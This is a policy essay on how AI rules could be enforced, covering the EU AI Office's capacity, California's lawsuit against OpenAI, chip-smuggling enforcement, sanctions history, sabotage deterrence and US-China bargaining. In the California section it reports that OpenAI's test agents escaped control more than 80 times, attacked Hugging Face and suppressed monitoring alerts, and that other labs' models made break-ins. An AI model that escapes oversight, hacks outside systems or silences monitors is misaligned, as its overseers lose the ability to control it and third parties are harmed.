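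The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the office's informal talks on compliance. This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, since the office put formal pressure on companies that hadn't responded to persuasion. If the answers are inadequate, the office can escalate by evaluating the models itself.

As of early October, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond these requests. Two months is a short time for an investigation, so this is not yet a sign of reluctance, but the office will soon need people to read the answers and challenge them. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The compliance team has roughly one person for each company in the second set of requests.

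Suppose a serious investigation takes four people 18 months, or six person-years. If the whole safety team did nothing else, it could complete about six investigations a year. That might be enough for the few developers of the most capable models, but not for the whole industry.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If each costs €150,000 a year, the total is €5.7 million a year, which is small compared with the fines at stake. A staff shortage that would cost so little to fix is partly a lack of will, though it would be the will of those who set the budget that is lacking, not that of the investigators.

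### Why early cases matter

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve." Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She also wanted the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

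The criminologist Mark Kleiman gave a reason for this kind of advice in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). Suppose each of three developers would gain $100 million from a violation, the fine is $200 million, and the authority can pursue only one case a year. If all three break the rule and the authority picks one at random, each expects to lose

$200 million × 1/3 ≈ $67 million,

so all three carry on. But if the other two comply, a developer that breaks the rule is certain to be fined $200 million, so it complies as well. The same staff and the same fine can therefore produce either widespread cheating or none.

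An authority that can punish only one of three developers can deter all three by announcing the order in which it will pursue them. If it promises to pursue developer A first, A complies. B then knows that it is next and complies too, and so does C.

This works only if violations are visible and the developers believe the authority will act. If they see a 60% chance that it will back down under pressure, developer A expects to lose only $80 million and breaks the rule. The approach can make up for a small office's shortage of staff, but not for doubts about its resolve.

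### American pressure on European fines

President Trump has given developers some reason for those doubts. In July 2026, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price," as Soares reported. The State Department had already barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners from entering the United States in December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under another digital law.

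The Commission fined Google anyway, so the pressure hasn't stopped enforcement. It may still have made the fines smaller. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has annual revenue of roughly $400 billion. The €890 million in fines is about a quarter of one percent of that, and the act allows up to 10%. But authorities rarely impose the maximum, and nobody outside the Commission knows how much it would have fined Google without the threats.

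Pressure can also work earlier, on the people who write the rules. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. European companies had also lobbied for a delay, so American pressure was at most part of the reason. The EU did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

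### California sues OpenAI under older law

State officials said California's frontier AI law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco, less than four months after it admitted its role in the attack.

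The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state doesn't need to prove that anyone died or that a catastrophe became more likely, the conditions that made SB 53 so hard to apply.

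The second is the law of public nuisance, which lets officials stop conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory polluting a river. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the social value of the tests.

He wants a court to order OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property it acquired unfairly, and pay $2,500 for each violation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that this amount would apply separately to each of the two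 defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts once against each defendant, the penalty is

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts have sometimes counted misleading statements instead. In a case about pelvic implants, Californian courts fined Johnson & Johnson $302 million at $1,250 per violation, because they counted about 240,000 misleading brochures and other communications. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, OpenAI could owe $2.5 billion.

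The court order could matter more than the money. It would cover the testing of unreleased models, which SB 53 barely addresses, and OpenAI would face further penalties for disobeying it. In effect, a judge would impose a safety rule that the legislature hasn't passed, though only on OpenAI.

### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI over a challenge" every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

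Bonta disputes the last point. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with a "smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted messages. The European Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer, but Bonta would have to ask a court to enforce his subpoena. By suing, he gains the right to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so the lawsuit may reveal more than the investigation did.

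The complaint about being singled out is partly justified, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models. But an authority that can't sue everyone has to choose, and Kleiman's argument suggests that starting with the most serious case is sensible. It would be unfair to stop there. Four non-profit organizations have already tried to extend enforcement to more companies, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks only for court orders. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which may be difficult for campaign groups.

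I'm more worried that other developers may respond to the case by keeping fewer records or publishing less. Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including the figure of 80 incidents and an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that recorded or disclosed less would have been harder to sue. The state could reduce this problem by asking for lower penalties when a company reports promptly and answers fully.

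### How far older law can stretch

General laws are useful when a new statute has gaps, because they don't depend on a list of harms drawn up in advance. Other states have also used them against OpenAI. The Associated Press counted at least eight state lawsuits over alleged harm from ChatGPT to children and other users, and the Florida Attorney General's Office based its case partly on a state ban on unfair practices. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot. It acted under a law on online platforms that legislators wrote before chatbots became popular.

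This flexibility makes the law hard to predict. A developer can't look up how secure a testing environment must be to avoid creating a public nuisance, and OpenAI may argue that an attack on one company didn't affect a considerable number of people, as the law requires. Courts have split on similar claims. Californian local governments won a nuisance case against manufacturers of lead paint, but the case lasted from 2000 to 2019 and ended in a $305 million settlement, far below the $1.15 billion the trial judge had ordered. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

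Even if Bonta loses, the lawsuit is good evidence of will, because California has a lot of money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that venture capitalists invested $366 billion in the state's technology companies in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Ireland also depends on a few companies, but Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so he can more easily bring a case that the rest of the government might find inconvenient.

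### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies across the industry. On September 30, 2026, a senior official told Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over potential dangers to consumers. Reuters called the investigation the first official American enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents (Singh, *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*). Separately, Iowa's attorney general is leading 15 states in seeking information from OpenAI about the attack.

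The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices in any state, so it covers much the same subject matter as Bonta. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2021, the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of recovering money for consumers. Penalties for violating an order can still be large, but they can take years. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

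The president's control over the FTC raises a bigger doubt about whether it will act. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That December, he signed an executive order against state AI laws, which also told the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides them. He has resisted calls to slow AI development, and he signed the voluntary White House accord the day before the official confirmed the investigation. An agency so close to the president may well investigate, but it would struggle to impose a remedy he opposed. State attorneys general from both parties have fewer reasons to hold back, and a group of them wrote to Congress in September to ask for immediate action on large AI models.

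### Catching chip smugglers

Enforcing American limits on chip exports takes police work as well as legal work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these limits, but in 2025 it had fewer than 200 enforcement agents for all controlled American exports, from machine tools to aircraft parts. It had only about a dozen officers abroad and made somewhat more than a thousand checks a year on how foreign buyers used their purchases.

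Smugglers typically resell chips through companies in other countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

Prosecutors have brought larger cases since then. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty, and he faced up to ten years in prison. At about $30,000 a chip, the case covered about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the middle estimate for 2024. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth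 of servers.

Individual smugglers risk prison, but companies face weaker penalties. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, the bureau's largest penalty of its kind, for selling to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The bureau estimated that this was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. By the rule F ≥ g/p, a fine of twice the gain deters only companies that expect to be caught at least half the time, and with so few agents, most companies have no reason to expect that.

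This looks like a shortage of means, and Congress has begun to address it by raising the bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026. Help from other governments would also be valuable, since American agents can't search a warehouse abroad on their own authority. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, declared that they would work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA (2026). The declaration won't achieve much unless the ten countries also assign customs officers and investigators to this work. Malaysia, which American officials had worried was a route for diverted chips, isn't one of the ten.

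But the government has also been inconsistent about what it wants to prevent. On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Licensing some sales while prosecuting smugglers may make sense, for example because it lets the government know who the buyers are. Still, companies and foreign governments have less reason to take risks or spend money enforcing a limit that the president may lift in a trade deal, and hiring more agents won't change that.

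## Can a state be made to comply?

American prosecutors can send a chip smuggler to prison, but no police force has authority over governments. The nearest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which can order all UN members to stop trading with a state or authorize them to attack it. Either measure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The United States and China, the two countries most likely to build a superintelligence, can therefore each block such action against themselves or their friends.

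States can still restrict trade with a violator without the council's approval. Researchers have spent forty years arguing about how often this works.

### The dispute over economic sanctions

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known data in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The third edition (2007) covers 204 sanctions attempts since 1914. The researchers scored each attempt from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. If a target gave in completely (4) but the sanctions contributed little (2), the attempt scored 8 and counted as a failure. By this test, 70 attempts (34%) succeeded.

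Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases when the sanctioning states wanted a modest change of policy, but in only 21% when they wanted to stop a military adventure.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the American political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands and no other explanation was more credible. Just five cases, or 4% of the 115, met both conditions. He thought force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and he found no evidence in eight that the target had conceded. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and three as impossible to judge.

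Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace war, while she and her colleagues were asking whether sanctions help alongside other measures. For a coalition that already has inspectors and control over AI chips, Hufbauer and colleagues' figure is a rough guide to what sanctions might add. Pape's is more relevant to a government hoping that sanctions alone will stop a determined rival.

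The success rate also depends on which cases are counted. A target that can't withstand sanctions has good reason to concede when threatened, so the sanctions that governments actually impose tend to fall on stubborn targets. Suppose governments threaten 100 states and 40 concede at once. The governments then sanction the other 60, and 15 of those concede. The success rate is 25% if we count only imposed sanctions, but 55% if we count all threats.

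Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues built a dataset of 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 that includes threats nobody carried out. It contains many more successes, and threats alone often worked. However, many of its cases are the kind of trade dispute that Pape left out, where the target had little at stake. Governments also may not bother to threaten a state they expect to refuse, which would raise the success rate.

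A state that saw advanced AI as the key to military superiority would resemble the hardest cases in these datasets, so even 34% is probably too high an estimate for it.

### Italy, North Korea, Iran and Canada

Averages don't show how much a state can gain by holding out. The table compares four cases in which the targets had very different things at stake.

| Target | Sanction | Gain from defiance | Result |
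|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | League of Nations embargo on arms, loans and many goods, but not oil | An empire in Ethiopia | Italy conquered Ethiopia and the League lifted the sanctions |
| North Korea, since 2006 | UN bans on most exports and a cap on oil imports | A deterrent against attack | North Korea kept its weapons |
| Iran, since 2006 | UN, American and European sanctions, then air strikes | The option of building a bomb | Iran accepted limits in 2015 and exceeded them from 2019, after the United States left the deal |
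| Canada, 2011–12 | A stricter emissions target later and a ban on selling permits | About C$14 billion in permits it didn't have to buy | Canada withdrew before the penalty applied |

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and about fifty members agreed to punish the invasion. From November 18, they stopped buying Italian goods and stopped selling Italy arms, rubber and several metals. They left out oil, which Italy had to import. Britain and France wanted Mussolini's help against Germany and feared he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. The United States wasn't a member and might have sold Italy more oil anyway.

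In February 1936, the League's experts estimated that a universal oil embargo would become effective within three and a half months. If the embargo had started with the other sanctions, it would have become effective by early March, two months before Italian troops took Addis Ababa. Hitler's interpreter later reported that Mussolini had admitted an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Mussolini may have been exaggerating, but the sanctions the League chose hurt Italy without stopping its army.

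**North Korea** withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council tightened its sanctions after later tests, and by the end of 2017 they covered about 90% of the country's exports. The sanctions hurt, and at a summit in Hanoi in 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from the most damaging ones. President Trump considered the offer too small, and the talks collapsed. North Korean officials often mention Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his nuclear programme and was later overthrown and killed in a war in which NATO bombed his forces.

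For fifteen years, a UN panel of experts reported on how North Korea evaded the sanctions. In March 2024, thirteen members of the Security Council voted to renew the panel, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia was by then buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine. One government's change of interest thus weakened both the economic pressure and the means of detecting violations, a clear case of shared failure. Eleven countries have since formed their own monitoring team, but it lacks the UN's authority.

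**Iran** is a better example of what sanctions can achieve. In 2012, the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalized foreign banks that handled payments for it, which cut Iran's oil exports by about half. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to reduce its stock of enriched uranium by 98% and admit more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly found that it kept within the main limits. Trump left the deal anyway in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. By June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

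Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on June 22. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then restricted inspections, and inspectors could no longer verify where the 440 kilograms were. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and began a larger war. In November, Trump was still raising the nuclear dispute, saying that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping shared an interest in ensuring that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

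The 2015 deal also included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognize them, so the mechanism restored the sanctions without getting every state to enforce them.

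Iran's experience also shows that a target must believe sanctions will end if it complies. Let g be its gain from defiance, S the cost of the sanctions and r the probability that relief will last. Defying the sanctions leaves it with g − S, while complying leaves it with −(1 − r)S. It does better to comply when

r × S ≥ g, or equivalently r ≥ g/S.

If defiance is worth $30 billion to the target and the sanctions cost it $50 billion, it needs to be at least 60% confident that relief will last before it complies. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the next American president will restore the sanctions, they must cost it at least $60 billion to persuade it to comply.

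Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before it could be penalized for missing its target. It had promised to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–12 at 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess, plus another 30% of it, in the next period and couldn't sell emission permits in the meantime. Canada gave a year's notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the end of the 2008–12 period. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying would have meant spending about C$14 billion on foreign permits.

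The withdrawal was legal, and North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI treaty could partly address this by requiring that any chips a state obtained as a member stay under inspection after it leaves, though the state would still have to let the inspectors in.

### What the MIRI draft would do about a state that refuses

An AI treaty would also have to deal with states that never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without controlling others, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore offer outsiders benefits for joining, such as security and access to computing for permitted uses, and would ban sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to those that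 refused.

If a state tried to build a superintelligence anyway, the coalition's members could first try to stop it with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could escalate their efforts to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which might include sabotage or military force.

Economic sanctions might be too slow to make a state comply with rules on AI development. Iran accepted the nuclear deal nine years after the first UN sanctions, while a site with 100,000 H100-equivalent chips can perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. If it took 10^28 operations, the same site would need more than three years, and sanctions might have time to work.

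Scher and colleagues accept that a country could break out of their agreement quickly because it would still have its chips, whereas if everyone dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue using existing models, and rely on strong verification and the political will to intervene.

### Deterrence by sabotage

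In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will stop one another from building superintelligence even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a great power to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and to sabotage it. Because every great power knows this, they argue, none would gain by making an all-out attempt.

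They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The mildest form of sabotage would be covert, such as an insider or hacker spoiling a training run. A state could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing it.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* explains why China might take such risks. A superintelligence might disable nuclear weapons, for example through cyberattacks, and so remove the threat of retaliation that has kept the great powers from fighting. If Chinese planners thought the United States was about to build a superintelligence, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. They might then try limited strikes or cyberattacks, well short of nuclear war.

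MAIM has an advantage over an ordinary sanction because sabotage can stop a project before the violator gains anything from it. But several things have to go right for it to work. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the argument for MAIM into three claims and weighs the criticisms of each.

A rough version of the chain shows how quickly doubts add up. Suppose there is a 70% chance that China would consider an American project a mortal threat, a 50% chance that it would then detect and sabotage the project in time, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down afterwards. The probability that sabotage stops the project is

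0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21%.

These numbers are invented, but there are real reasons for doubt at each step. Chinese leaders might not believe that superintelligence is possible, or that the United States is close to building it. They might also expect to catch up soon after the United States does. Those doubts would make war less likely, but they would also weaken the deterrent.

### Mistakes, escalation and the law

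A state that relies on sabotage may attack a project that broke no rule. Suppose the world has 1,000 large data centres, of which ten are secretly working on superintelligence. An intelligence agency correctly flags nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

of the sites it flags are guilty, even though the agency is right about 95% of the innocent ones. In 1998, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because it believed the factory was involved in making nerve gas. The evidence turned out to be weak.

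A coalition can demand an inspection before it attacks. If the inspection is as accurate as the first check and independent of it, about 77% of the sites that fail both will be real violations. That is much better than the first check alone, but still not good enough to justify a bombing. A coalition should therefore begin with measures it can reverse, such as stopping chip deliveries, and treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a reason for suspicion. It has time for this only if it finds the project early.

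Even a justified attack could start a war. Sabotage doesn't always lead to one. Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran didn't go to war over it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the virus delayed its programme only briefly. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Attacking China would be far riskier today.

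Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by having states explain in advance which projects would provoke them and build data centres far from cities. Clear warnings would help, but gradual improvements to a company's models are harder to recognize than a missile launch, so the two sides could sincerely disagree about whether a project had crossed the line.

Bombing a data centre would also usually be illegal. The UN Charter bans the use of force except with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defence against an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. But training a model isn't an armed attack, and fear of what a rival might do with it years later is a much weaker basis for using force. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the council unanimously condemned the strike.

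Members of a treaty could avoid part of this problem by agreeing beforehand to measures such as remote shutdown of their own chips, but that agreement wouldn't bind outsiders. A state can answer some breaches of international law with acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its own obligations, but these countermeasures can't legally involve force. They also require a breach, and a state that never signed the treaty may not have committed one. Governments do break the law on force, and might do so if they feared for their survival. But a coalition that broke it would find it harder to persuade others to respect its treaty.

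### Would the United States and China restrain themselves?

Nobody would need to threaten the United States or China if both were better off limiting frontier AI development. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their follow-up, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes constraints the two governments could verify, report on and audit.

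An article in Fortune (2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Cooperation is stable because neither hunter wants to swap a share of the stag for a rabbit. Mutual distrust is also stable, because neither can catch a stag alone. This comparison contradicts the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

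A small example shows when the race is a stag hunt. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 50 to each country, and winning the race is worth 100, while losing it is worth 0. If either country races, there is a probability c of a disaster that costs both of them 100. A country that races alone gets 100(1 − c) − 100c on average, so it prefers to match the other's restraint when

50 > 100 − 200c, or c > 25%.

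Below a 25% risk of disaster, racing is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each country prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. If both race and each has an even chance of winning, each gets 50(1 − c) − 100c. Comparing the two options gives the confidence a country needs before restraint is the better choice:

q ≥ (1 − c) / 3c.

| Risk of disaster | Confidence needed that the other country will hold back |
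|---|---|
| 20% | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |

Verification and beliefs about risk can therefore partly substitute for each other. Governments that are more afraid of AI need less proof of each other's restraint. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that an agreement could work without trust if the two countries shared warning signs and had enforceable brakes, but that each must be confident the other is also constrained.

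A Lawfare article also argues that the closer a race for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes for both sides. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, finds that racing isn't always a country's best strategy and that a moratorium can serve its interests under certain conditions.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a gloomier view, which describes a "suicide region" where both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Since both would suffer from a disaster but only the winner would gain supremacy, each ignores the risk and races. In the example above, ignoring the risk makes sense if the other country is certain to race, because the risk is then the same whether or not one joins in. But if the other country would hold back, ignoring the risk is a mistake,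 because a country that raced alone would create it. The suicide region is the bad outcome of a stag hunt, and better verification could help both countries escape it.

The current American government doesn't seem to think it is in a stag hunt. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins," according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that its promises would be impossible to check. Sacks is too pessimistic about checking the largest training runs, which need sites that satellites can see, but his concern is reasonable for smaller ones.

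China may also have reasons to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get both countries to agree to slow down. The United States would use pressure to get the deal signed, but self-interest would have to help keep it in force. The deal still wouldn't bind the next competitor, so the two countries would also have to restrain others.

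### Could China enforce a treaty at home?

Even a Chinese government that wanted to comply would have to make its companies and local officials comply too. Some treaty proposals assume that each country will have a regulator independent of politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, so they couldn't easily act against a developer whose success the party's leaders wanted. When the leaders want action, regulators can act very quickly. In November 2020, they halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

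Local governments are another problem, because officials gain from growth and investment in their area. They might protect a successful AI developer by delaying an inspection or softening a safety report. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to improve the readings, and a court jailed several of them in 2017. In Hebei and Shandong provinces, local governments under-reported pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

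The same two provinces were the main source of a large illegal release of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol. Scientists traced it partly through monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions had fallen by 2019 after a Chinese crackdown. The central government corrected a serious violation once outsiders had found it, which is encouraging, but air sampling can't detect a secret training run.

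An AI treaty could rely less on a regulator's independence and more on technical competence and outside checks. China already does this with its civilian nuclear industry, where international inspectors visit some facilities and work alongside Chinese agencies. The treaty could offer local officials training and equipment, which would help them comply and let outsiders see what they were doing.

China's incentives may also change. A country that depends on foreign chips has more to lose from breaking a treaty than one that makes its own, so the threat of losing access to them will weaken if Chinese chipmakers catch up.

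None of these problems is unique to China. American states compete for data centres too, and an American president abandoned the Iran deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. Chinese negotiators have at least as much reason to ask whether the next American government would keep its word.

### The talks after Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk but have not agreed to any limits. Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Each side was to notify the other of serious incidents, but shortly before the leaders met again in November, VOA reported that the mechanism was not yet operational.

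They met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

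Bessent's account is hard to treat as an enforceable norm. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to the Czech Centrum.cz report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in a minute might satisfy the wording, and no outsider could tell that this was happening.

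The Chinese account also included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

In November, the United States increased the economic pressure by introducing new limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. China threatened countermeasures but extended its pause on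 restricting exports of critical minerals to the United States. The two countries' trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Limits that could cut China's expected compute by more than a third might give the United States the leverage Salib wants. But American officials present them as a way to stay ahead, and haven't offered to lift them in exchange for restraint. Under the rule r × S ≥ g, a sanction that stays in place whatever the target does has an r of zero, so however severe it is, it gives China no reason to accept limits on its AI.

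## Does combining enforcers work in practice?

States are more likely to comply with a rule if doing so frees them from a trade restriction, and more likely still if someone helps them pay for compliance. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offered both and is the best evidence that combining enforcers can work. In Iraq, inspections, sanctions and force ended several weapons programmes in the 1990s, but ordinary Iraqis suffered terribly and a war followed anyway. American mortgage lending before 2008 also had many enforcers, and nearly all of them failed at once.

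### Trade limits and a fund

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which the OECD described as a novel use of trade restrictions. An outsider could still make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. But it could sell them only to other outsiders, and that market shrank every time another country joined.

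Poorer countries wanted refrigerators and couldn't easily afford the substitutes. They got ten to fifteen extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, to help pay for the switch. It began with $240 million. Later grants could be larger than that, such as the $265 million that IISD (2011) reported for China to cut its use of HCFCs, an early substitute that also damages ozone. The fund pays in instalments, and a country must meet agreed conditions before it gets the next one, according to UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*. (UNEP is the UN's environment agency.)

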